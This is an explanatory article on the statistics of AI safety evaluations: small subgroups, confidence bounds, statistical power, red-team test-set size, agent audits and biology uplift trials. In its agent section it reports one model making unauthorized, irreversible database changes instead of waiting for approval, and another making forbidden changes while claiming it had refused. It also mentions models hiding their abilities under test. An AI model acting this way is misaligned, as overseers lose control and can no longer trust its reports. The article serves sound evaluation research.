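# How safety evaluations report subgroups and threat categories with too little data

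## What a test with few cases can and cannot show

A safety evaluation tests how often or how severely a system causes harm. To test a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, evaluators usually send it prompts, many of them harmful requests, and count the replies that break a rule. Evaluators of drugs count side effects among patients, and evaluators of police face recognition count the people the software wrongly matches. Besides a total, evaluators usually also want a result for each subgroup, which is a part of the tested population, such as people over 65 or speakers of one language. They also want a result for each threat category, which is a kind of harm that is tested separately, such as help with biological weapons. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), for example, uses SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 risk categories.

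Each time a test set is divided further, fewer cases remain in each subgroup. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, started with 5,000 diabetes patients, a reasonable number for testing a model that predicts who will return to hospital. Of these, 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Splitting the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

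Results from groups this small are often inconclusive, meaning they are compatible with both acceptable and unacceptable levels of harm. Evaluators commonly *omit* the group's result, *pool* several groups or categories into one figure, as when a handful of small ethnic groups become "other", or *label* the result with a verdict such as "no significant difference" or "no evidence of harm". Herlihy and colleagues describe exclusion and merging as the usual treatment of small groups, and they warn that harms to those groups may then go unnoticed. There can be good reasons for any of these choices, but readers may mistake the omission, the pooled figure or the label for a finding of safety.

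### Thirty clean prompts

Suppose a developer sends a model 2,000 harmful requests in many languages, and the model gives a harmful answer to 40 of them, a failure rate of 2%. Thirty of the requests are in one language, and the model gives no harmful answers to those.

If the model's true failure rate in that language is *p* and the prompts are independent, it handles all thirty safely with probability (1 − *p*)^30. At a true rate of 5%, two and a half times its overall rate, the model would still produce a clean result 21% of the time. At 2%, its overall rate, the chance is 55%, so a clean result is the most likely outcome even if the model is no safer in that language than it is overall.

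The usual way to find an upper bound on the true failure rate *p* is to raise *p* until the probability of seeing no failures in 30 cases falls to 5%, the conventional cutoff. Solving (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. This is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula for zero events in *n* cases, 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and larger for lower confidence levels.

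By the rule of three, the upper bound after zero events in *n* trials is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For thirty prompts, the rule gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

| Prompts, all clean | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 5% | If the true rate is 2% |
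|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 60% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 21% | 55% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5% | 30% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

The *n* in the rule is the number of cases in the group. The other 1,970 prompts do not lower the bound for this language unless the evaluator assumes that languages resemble one another. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule within age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

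Surgeons needed a reminder of this in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and many were reporting series of operations without a single death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had recorded a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They add that a higher bound means less is known about the surgeons in the smaller series, not that those surgeons were more dangerous.

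The upper bound is one end of a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the 40 failures in 2,000, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.7%. For a language with 3 failures in 30, it runs from about 2% to 27%, so the true failure rate could be ordinary or alarming. Such intervals are still uncommon in AI testing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the usual practice as judging scores by eye, without estimating uncertainty. In its simulations, most methods for comparing pass/fail scores became unreliable in small samples.

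Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that the upper bound is "conservative" when it should be candid. In one of their examples, doctors know that an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues would instead start from what doctors already believed, give that belief the weight of 28 patients, and arrive at an upper figure of 0.11%. In another example, using the upper bound makes an illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder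 at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using their own best estimate of that rate.

An upper bound is a poor best guess and should not be used as one in later calculations. But the reassuring figure of 0.11% for the contrast agent depends on assuming that the new agent is probably much like the old one, which is largely what a safety test is meant to check. Readers who have the bound and the count can add such an assumption themselves, whereas it is hard to remove if they have only the blended figure.

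### Power, and the absence-of-evidence fallacy

Power is the probability that a test detects a harm or difference of a stated size if it exists. If one harmful reply counts as detection, a test of thirty prompts has 79% power against a true failure rate of 5%, because it would produce no harmful replies the other 21% of the time. Its power falls to 45% against a rate of 2% and to 26% against a rate of 1%. A figure for power is therefore meaningless without the size of the harm.

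Ignoring power leads to the mistake Altman and Bland (1995) described in a *BMJ* note titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when the P value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no real difference, is above 5%. Clinical trials with such results were often called "negative", which implied they had shown there was no difference. Altman and Bland point out that these trials had usually only failed to show that there was one.

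One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. This gave the trial a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, if it existed. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. In another example, the same mistake made doctors slow to recognise the value of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack were statistically significant individually, but together they showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

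Treating a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none does more damage when the effect is a harm. A drug company whose small trial fails to show a benefit usually has a reason to run a larger one, because it wanted to find a benefit, but a developer whose small test fails to show a harm may be content with that result. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) noticed a similar incentive in *Replication of null results*, which discusses projects that repeat earlier experiments. If two non-significant results count as a successful replication, researchers can virtually always succeed by keeping the samples small. In the language example, cutting the thirty prompts to ten would raise the chance of seeing no failures from 21% to 60% if the true failure rate were 5%.

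### When a clean result is evidence of safety

A clean result is evidence of safety if the test would probably have caught the harm had it been there. To judge this, the evaluator needs to set a tolerance, the highest acceptable harm rate, before testing. Otherwise they could pick one that the data happen to meet. Thirty clean prompts put the upper bound on the harm rate at 9.5%, which is low enough for a tolerance of 10% but inconclusive for a tolerance of 5%, where 59 clean prompts would be enough.

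Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter, and confidence intervals, which let readers make the same check themselves. Small samples can be enough when the harm is common. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, that is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Rare harms require far more cases, and showing that a harm occurs less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without it.

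An inconclusive result still provides some evidence. If someone initially thought the model's failure rate in the language was equally likely to be 2% or 5%, thirty prompts without a failure should lower their probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 28%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) develops this reasoning into a general measure of how much evidence a clean result provides, and finds that current AI test sets are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

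A test will probably catch a problem only if it has enough cases and can reliably recognise the problem when it occurs. When a study reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If the software that grades a model's replies recognises only half of the harmful ones, and it flags none of 30 replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 19% instead of 9.5%.

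The prompts must also resemble what users will send. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of unrepresentative samples, using a collection of conversations in which people had rated every reply. They made replies the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the 95% intervals narrowed but the error did not shrink, so the intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time.

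Test sets do not measure all threat categories equally well. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared several test sets and found that their results agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content than on privacy, political campaigning, or hate and violence. A clean result on privacy may therefore be partly due to the choice of test set, and adding more prompts of the same sort would not reveal this.

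### Comparing one group with another

A finding of "no significant difference" concerns the gap between groups, which is harder to measure than the failure rate of one group. In the earlier example of thirty prompts, the language would need at least three failures to be significantly worse than the overall 2% rate by the usual 5% standard. If the true failure rate in the language were 5%, three or more failures would occur only 19% of the time, so an evaluator would report "no significant difference" in 81% of tests. At a true rate of 10%, five times the overall rate, the evaluator would still report no significant difference 41% of the time.

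Comparing an effect between two subgroups takes more data than measuring it overall, even when the subgroups are the same size. Suppose a developer adds a safety filter, sends 1,000 prompts to the old version and 1,000 to the new one, and sees failures fall from 4% to 2%. The standard error of that two-point drop, the typical size of the chance error in it, is about 0.76 points. Half of the prompts are in English and half in other languages, and the developer wants to know whether the filter works equally well in both groups. The drop in each group is measured on half as many prompts, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 1.08 points. Subtracting one drop from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 1.5 points, twice that of the overall drop. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the developer would need four times the data,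 8,000 prompts in total, to detect a two-point gap between the groups as clearly as the two-point overall drop.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows that with *N* people and a spread of σ in their outcomes, the standard error is 2σ/√*N* for the overall effect and 4σ/√*N* for the difference in effect between two halves of the sample. The 16 in the title also assumes that this difference is half as large as the overall effect, in which case a study with 80% power for the overall effect has 10% power for the difference. Gelman presents this as an assumption about typical cases. If the effect exists in one half and is absent in the other, detecting the difference takes no more data than detecting the overall effect.

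Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) simulated trials in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, and their results agree with the algebra. Detecting a subgroup difference as large as the overall effect took four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, and detecting one less than a fifth as large took a hundred times or more. In a later paper, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), they found that a trial designed with 80% power to detect the overall effect has 29% power to detect a subgroup difference of the same size. They advise caution when a trial appears to show no subgroup difference, unless it was large enough to detect one. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), writing for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, also say that failing to find a difference does not show that the overall result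 applies to everyone.

The risk of false alarms is the best argument evaluators have for not reporting every small group. Ten independent tests at the 5% level, with nothing to find, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. For 44 categories the chance is about 90%. An evaluator who reported every alarm would mostly be reporting noise. This is a reason to correct for the number of tests or to report intervals instead of verdicts, but not to assume that categories with no reported problem are safe.

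### Pooling and partial pooling

Pooling all 2,000 prompts reduces the noise but hides the group's result, because its thirty prompts are only 1.5% of the total. Had the model failed three of them instead of none, there would have been 43 failures in all, and the overall rate would have risen from 2.0% to 2.15%. Had it failed all thirty, the overall rate would have been 3.5%. The pooled rate is a good measure of how often the model fails on this mix of prompts, but it is close to useless for someone who speaks that group's language.

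With partial pooling, the evaluator estimates each group separately but pulls the estimate toward the overall average, strongly for small groups and weakly for large ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends it for language-model tests because it gives steadier estimates than either complete pooling or none. The simplest method is to add imaginary cases. Suppose a language has 3 failures in 30 prompts, a raw rate of 10%, and the overall rate is 2%. Giving the overall rate the weight of 100 prompts means adding 100 imaginary prompts with 2 failures, so the estimate becomes (3 + 2) / (30 + 100), or 3.8%. For a language with 300 failures in 3,000 prompts, the same addition lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.7%.

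An evaluator can use the data to set the weight, rather than choosing a number such as 100 arbitrarily. In the model that Kawano and colleagues build on, a group's own result gets the weight σ²/(σ² + *d*), where *d* is the uncertainty in that result and σ² measures how much groups truly differ from the average. The evaluator estimates σ² from all the groups together. The more the groups differ, the more weight each group's own result gets. Kawano and colleagues tested the approach on data sets in which they knew every true value, and their partially pooled estimates were closer to the truth than separate ones. Herlihy and colleagues, using a related method, found the largest gains in small subgroups.

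These gains are averages over many groups, and the estimate for a group that really is unusual gets worse. Giving the overall rate a weight of 100 prompts assumes that only about one language in 2,800 has a true failure rate above 10%. If the language with three failures is one of those exceptions, partial pooling will underestimate its failure rate. The estimate would have been 6.8% with a weight of 20 and 2.2% with a weight of 1,000. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions matter most in the smallest groups, where there is the least data to check them.

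The same thing happens to the language with thirty clean prompts. Partial pooling with a weight of 100 raises its estimate from zero to 1.5%, which is sensible, and lowers its upper bound from 9.5% to 3.6%. Against a tolerance of 5%, the result changes from inconclusive to acceptable, even though the test includes no new prompts in that language.

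## Red-team test sets that find no harmful answer

Red teaming means attacking a system to learn how it fails, often with a fixed set of harmful requests. Developers often report a clean result with a phrase such as "no harmful outputs observed". Public test sets are larger than the thirty prompts in the earlier example, but whether they are large enough depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

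Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, measures the worth of a clean result with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Let *p* be the harm rate of a dangerous model and *rp* that of an acceptable one, where *r* is a fraction below 1. For *n* independent prompts without a harmful answer, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

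Multiplying the initial odds that the model is dangerous by Λ gives the odds after the test. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer Λ is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety. Kaur usually sets *r* at 0.5, because the most common claim in safety reports is that a harm was halved.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%. The dangerous model is then 0.07 times as likely as the acceptable one to pass all 520 prompts. If a model was equally likely to be either kind before the test, a clean result lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. A clean result is weak evidence of safety in this second case because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts will usually get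 through 520 without a failure.

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*))

The rule of three uses the same approximation. When *r* is 0.5, cutting the odds of danger tenfold takes about 4.6/*p* prompts, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts.

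| Harm rate if the model is dangerous | Chance that such a model passes 520 prompts | Chance of danger after 520 clean prompts, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Kaur derives τ from the relative harm of two mistakes. If releasing a dangerous model is *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the initial odds that the model is dangerous are *O*, then τ = 1/(*L* × *O*). A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a wrong release 100 times worse than a needless delay should set τ to 0.01. That takes 915 prompts with no harmful answer for a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

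### Eight public test sets

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight test sets of 250 to 2,100 prompts. The analysis used assumed harm rates drawn from published estimates and treated the sets as differing only in size. The audit therefore shows what a test of each size can detect and does not rank the tests by quality. Some of them do not measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that models may wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

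If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Reducing its chance of passing to below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test sets contains. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight have at least that many. Kaur concludes that critics who dismiss safety test sets altogether go too far.

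Developers also use test sets to compare versions of a model, which is harder. If a new version halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench has 22.6% power to detect the improvement. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per version. Power is about as low for detecting the reverse change, so a developer whose update doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1% would usually find no significant difference. However, Kaur's simulations treat the two versions' results as independent. Testing both versions on the same prompts could raise the power if they tend to fail on the same prompts.

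A single harmful answer does not always count against a model. In a test of 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single one favors the lower rate. For rarer harms, a single harmful answer favors the higher rate. When a rate below about 0.13% is compared with half that rate, one harmful answer is stronger evidence for the higher rate than none would be for the lower. If testers can reproduce the failure, they have also shown that the model is capable of it, while no number of harmless answers can show that it isn't.

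Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging test sets for very rare harms and look for other evidence. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 prompts and only needs to halve the odds of danger, solving the formula for *p* gives a boundary of about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answer would not halve the odds. The result assumes that the prompts are roughly independent and that the grading rule stays fixed. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers would raise the measured rate and could make a threat category testable again, but the test would then measure something milder than the original harm.

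The boundary also depends on comparing the dangerous model with one half as harmful. It would be 0.7 in 100,000 if the comparison were with a model that never did harm. With the original comparison, it would rise to 4.6 in 100,000 if the evaluator wanted to cut the odds tenfold instead of halving them. Finding no harmful answers in 100,000 prompts would still support an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three. Kaur does not claim that any particular threat category lies below the boundary, since the rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are largely unmeasured.

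Rates this low matter because popular models handle billions of requests a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a harm with a one-in-a-million probability per request would happen about once a day, on average, in a service that handled a million requests daily.

These bounds apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages that real users sent to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. But most of those users were not attacking the model, so the comparison does not show how well the test sets represent real attackers' requests.

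### What counts as one trial

Test writers often produce many prompts from a single template, changing a name or a phrase each time. A model that refuses one of them will tend to refuse the rest, so 25 such prompts carry less information than 25 unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 520 prompts would count as about 153 unrelated ones.

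Using 153 in the formula for the upper bound would raise the bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur advises against this shortcut and recommends modeling the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each template its own failure rate. With the same numbers, its upper bound is about 1.2%, twice the uncorrected figure. Such corrections can overturn a finding, as in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review whose result on planted defects disappeared after the researchers corrected for clusters.

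Anthropic's 2023 model report for Claude 2 shows how counting failures by prompt instead of by answer can confuse readers. According to Kaur, the report listed four cases out of 328 prompts in which the model's answer was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. The report did not give the number of harmful answers. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur also notes that in one of the four cases the model misbehaved in about half of its answers, which suggests that the failures were clustered.

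Language models choose their words partly at random, so asking once can miss harmful answers that a model would give if asked again. Angell and colleagues sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to several small models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Grading errors may explain some of that increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if all the answers were harmless. The experiment still shows that a harmless answer to a prompt is weak evidence about the next answer to the same prompt.

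The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, because each run takes longer than a single answer, so evaluators tend to do fewer. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models access to simulated business databases and compared each database before and after every run to find unauthorized, irreversible changes. On a task where the agent was supposed to stop and wait for a review board's approval, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs (about 16%). At that rate, an auditor who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time. Four runs would still be slightly more likely than not to show no damage, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

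Even 18 runs may be too few, because the rate was estimated from only 32 runs. Its 95% interval is 5.3% to 32.8%, and if the true rate is at the low end, an auditor would need about 55 runs. Khurdi had also designated the tests of Claude models as exploratory before collecting the data. In the main development sample, which covered 13 combinations of model and task that had produced damage, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average. In a separate sample the average was 57.5%, but that sample had only five combinations, fewer than Khurdi's minimum of eight.

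No combination of model and task produced damage on every run. Khurdi concludes that auditors cannot declare an agent safe just because they find no task that always goes wrong. The tasks were designed to produce damage some of the time, though, so the results do not show how common intermittent failures are in ordinary use. More runs also will not reveal damage that the evaluator does not check for. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama-3.3-70b made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused, so anyone who graded only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

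### Concluding that a capability is absent

Some safety claims go further and state that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set out a statistical test for such claims in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The evaluator declares a tolerance and concludes that the capability is absent only if the data rule out a success rate at or above it. A capability that is "absent" in this sense may still appear at a rate below the tolerance.

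If the model never succeeds, this amounts to checking the upper bound, which for a tolerance of 1% again means 299 independent trials. Evaluators who test many capabilities need more, because each test is another chance to mistakenly declare a dangerous capability absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of those Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, the rate falls from 5% to 0.5% each, which requires 528 trials per capability. For 44 capabilities, it requires 675. The correction therefore adds fairly few trials per capability, and the size of the tolerance matters much more.

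Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. They also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support the accompanying claims that a capability was absent.

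Even many failures may show only that the testers did not know how to get the model to succeed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on some measure of a model's risk in deployment. The developer builds a task resembling the dangerous one, tries to draw out the model's best performance, and extrapolates from the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argued that evaluations cannot establish such upper bounds. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts that poor results can bound risk for models with low enough capabilities, provided there is evidence that the testers tried hard enough and the model did not deliberately underperform. It is less confident in this inference as a model's results approach the threshold for concern.

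Skilled testers can, in principle, overcome the limits of a fixed test set. Suppose an expert team attacks a model for as long as it takes, and such campaigns succeed 90% of the time against models with the dangerous capability and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answer to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, for instance because graders counted harmless answers as successes, the ratio would be 0.67, and its failure would be only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself make a red team's clean result convincing.

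To estimate how often a campaign succeeds when a model has the capability, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same campaign against a model known to have it. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of one. Positive controls take a lot of work because a whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply. If nine of ten campaigns against the control model succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a failed campaign against the new model would lower the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to about 30%, compared with about 10% if the true rate were 90%.

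Graders need positive controls too. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, one of three AI graders correctly rejected all 24 fake defects but marked all six real ones as unverified. A clean result from that grader would have been uninformative, and testing it only on fake defects would not have revealed the problem. A control model may also differ too much from the new model being tested. If the new model recognizes the test and hides its ability, while the control model does not, the success rate measured on the control model will be too high for the new model, and the clean result will look stronger than it is.

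### Estimating harms too rare to observe

Another way around the limit is to measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the answer it actually produced was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) did this in a small test, then used the riskiest prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among many more.

Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If *q* is the probability that a prompt produces the harmful answer, they compute the score −ln(−ln *q*) for each prompt. Among the riskiest prompts, this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harm, and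 the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. That tenfold increase in prompts reduces −ln *q* by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and each further tenfold increase should reduce it by a third again. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then have a chance of about 1.7%, although a test of 1,000 would almost certainly have shown no harm.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must often have been far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability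 of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test, but a popular model may receive millions of times as many requests as its developer tested. The forecasts also depend on future requests coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Even without an attacker, small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

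Angell and colleagues measured such small probabilities by altering the model. They shifted its internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's harm rate is about one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Its estimates for the rarest harms could not be checked against ordinary sampling, which had found no cases in 10,000 answers. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

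Estimates of very rare harms can give false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods for estimating how likely small models are to produce particular outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that would trigger the output often found none and estimated its probability as exactly zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which method was best depended on how heavily the researchers penalized underestimates, and they suggest that audits of catastrophic risks may do better with a method that tends to overestimate.

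## Trials of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology

A test set shows how a model answers harmful requests, but not whether the answers would help anyone do harm. To find out, researchers run uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without an AI model. Several of these trials concern biology, because developers and governments worry that chatbots could help people make biological weapons. Testing people takes far more time and money than running prompts through a model, so the trials tend to be small.

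### Two trials from 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested chatbots from summer 2023. They had 15 teams of three play attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two chatbots. After seven weeks, eight experts scored each written plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility.

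The plans made with chatbots were not significantly more or less viable than those made without them. According to a summary by AI CERTs, they scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a P value of 0.64. If that value came from a t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A trial this noisy would detect a true one-point improvement only about half the time. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in skill between teams probably mattered much more than the chatbots did.

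RAND's researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the chatbots could help with. DailyAI, a news site, reported that no team had produced a workable plan, which supports that conclusion. But with only eleven chatbot teams, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed is 24%. RAND nevertheless announced that current AI "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk", and a forum post by Lizka (2024) went further with the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*.

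OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half the biologists and half the students had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4, so there were four groups of 25 people. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to five tasks about creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know which answers involved GPT-4 scored them out of ten.

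Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. But 0.88 is an estimate, not the upper bound that "at most" suggests, and the true improvement could as easily be larger as smaller.

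In the same publication, OpenAI called the result inconclusive and said that the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI kept the trial small partly because each extra participant would learn more about creating biological threats. The headlines conveyed little of this caution. They included Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and, on a discussion forum, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, although the forum post included the caveat that the sample was too small to detect small effects. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials were better treated as guides to future research than as definitive findings.

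### Whether to correct for multiple comparisons

OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, 50 tests in all. Under the Bonferroni correction, each P value would therefore have to fall below 0.1% instead of 5%. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

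Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction was unnecessary and made the risk look smaller than it was. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one looks interesting, whereas this trial was clearly designed from the start to test whether a chatbot makes people more accurate.

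The correction can greatly reduce a trial's power. Suppose a chatbot raises scores by half a standard deviation, or half the typical spread between people. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the improvement 54% of the time. Correcting for ten tests would cut that to 19%, and for 50 tests to 8%.
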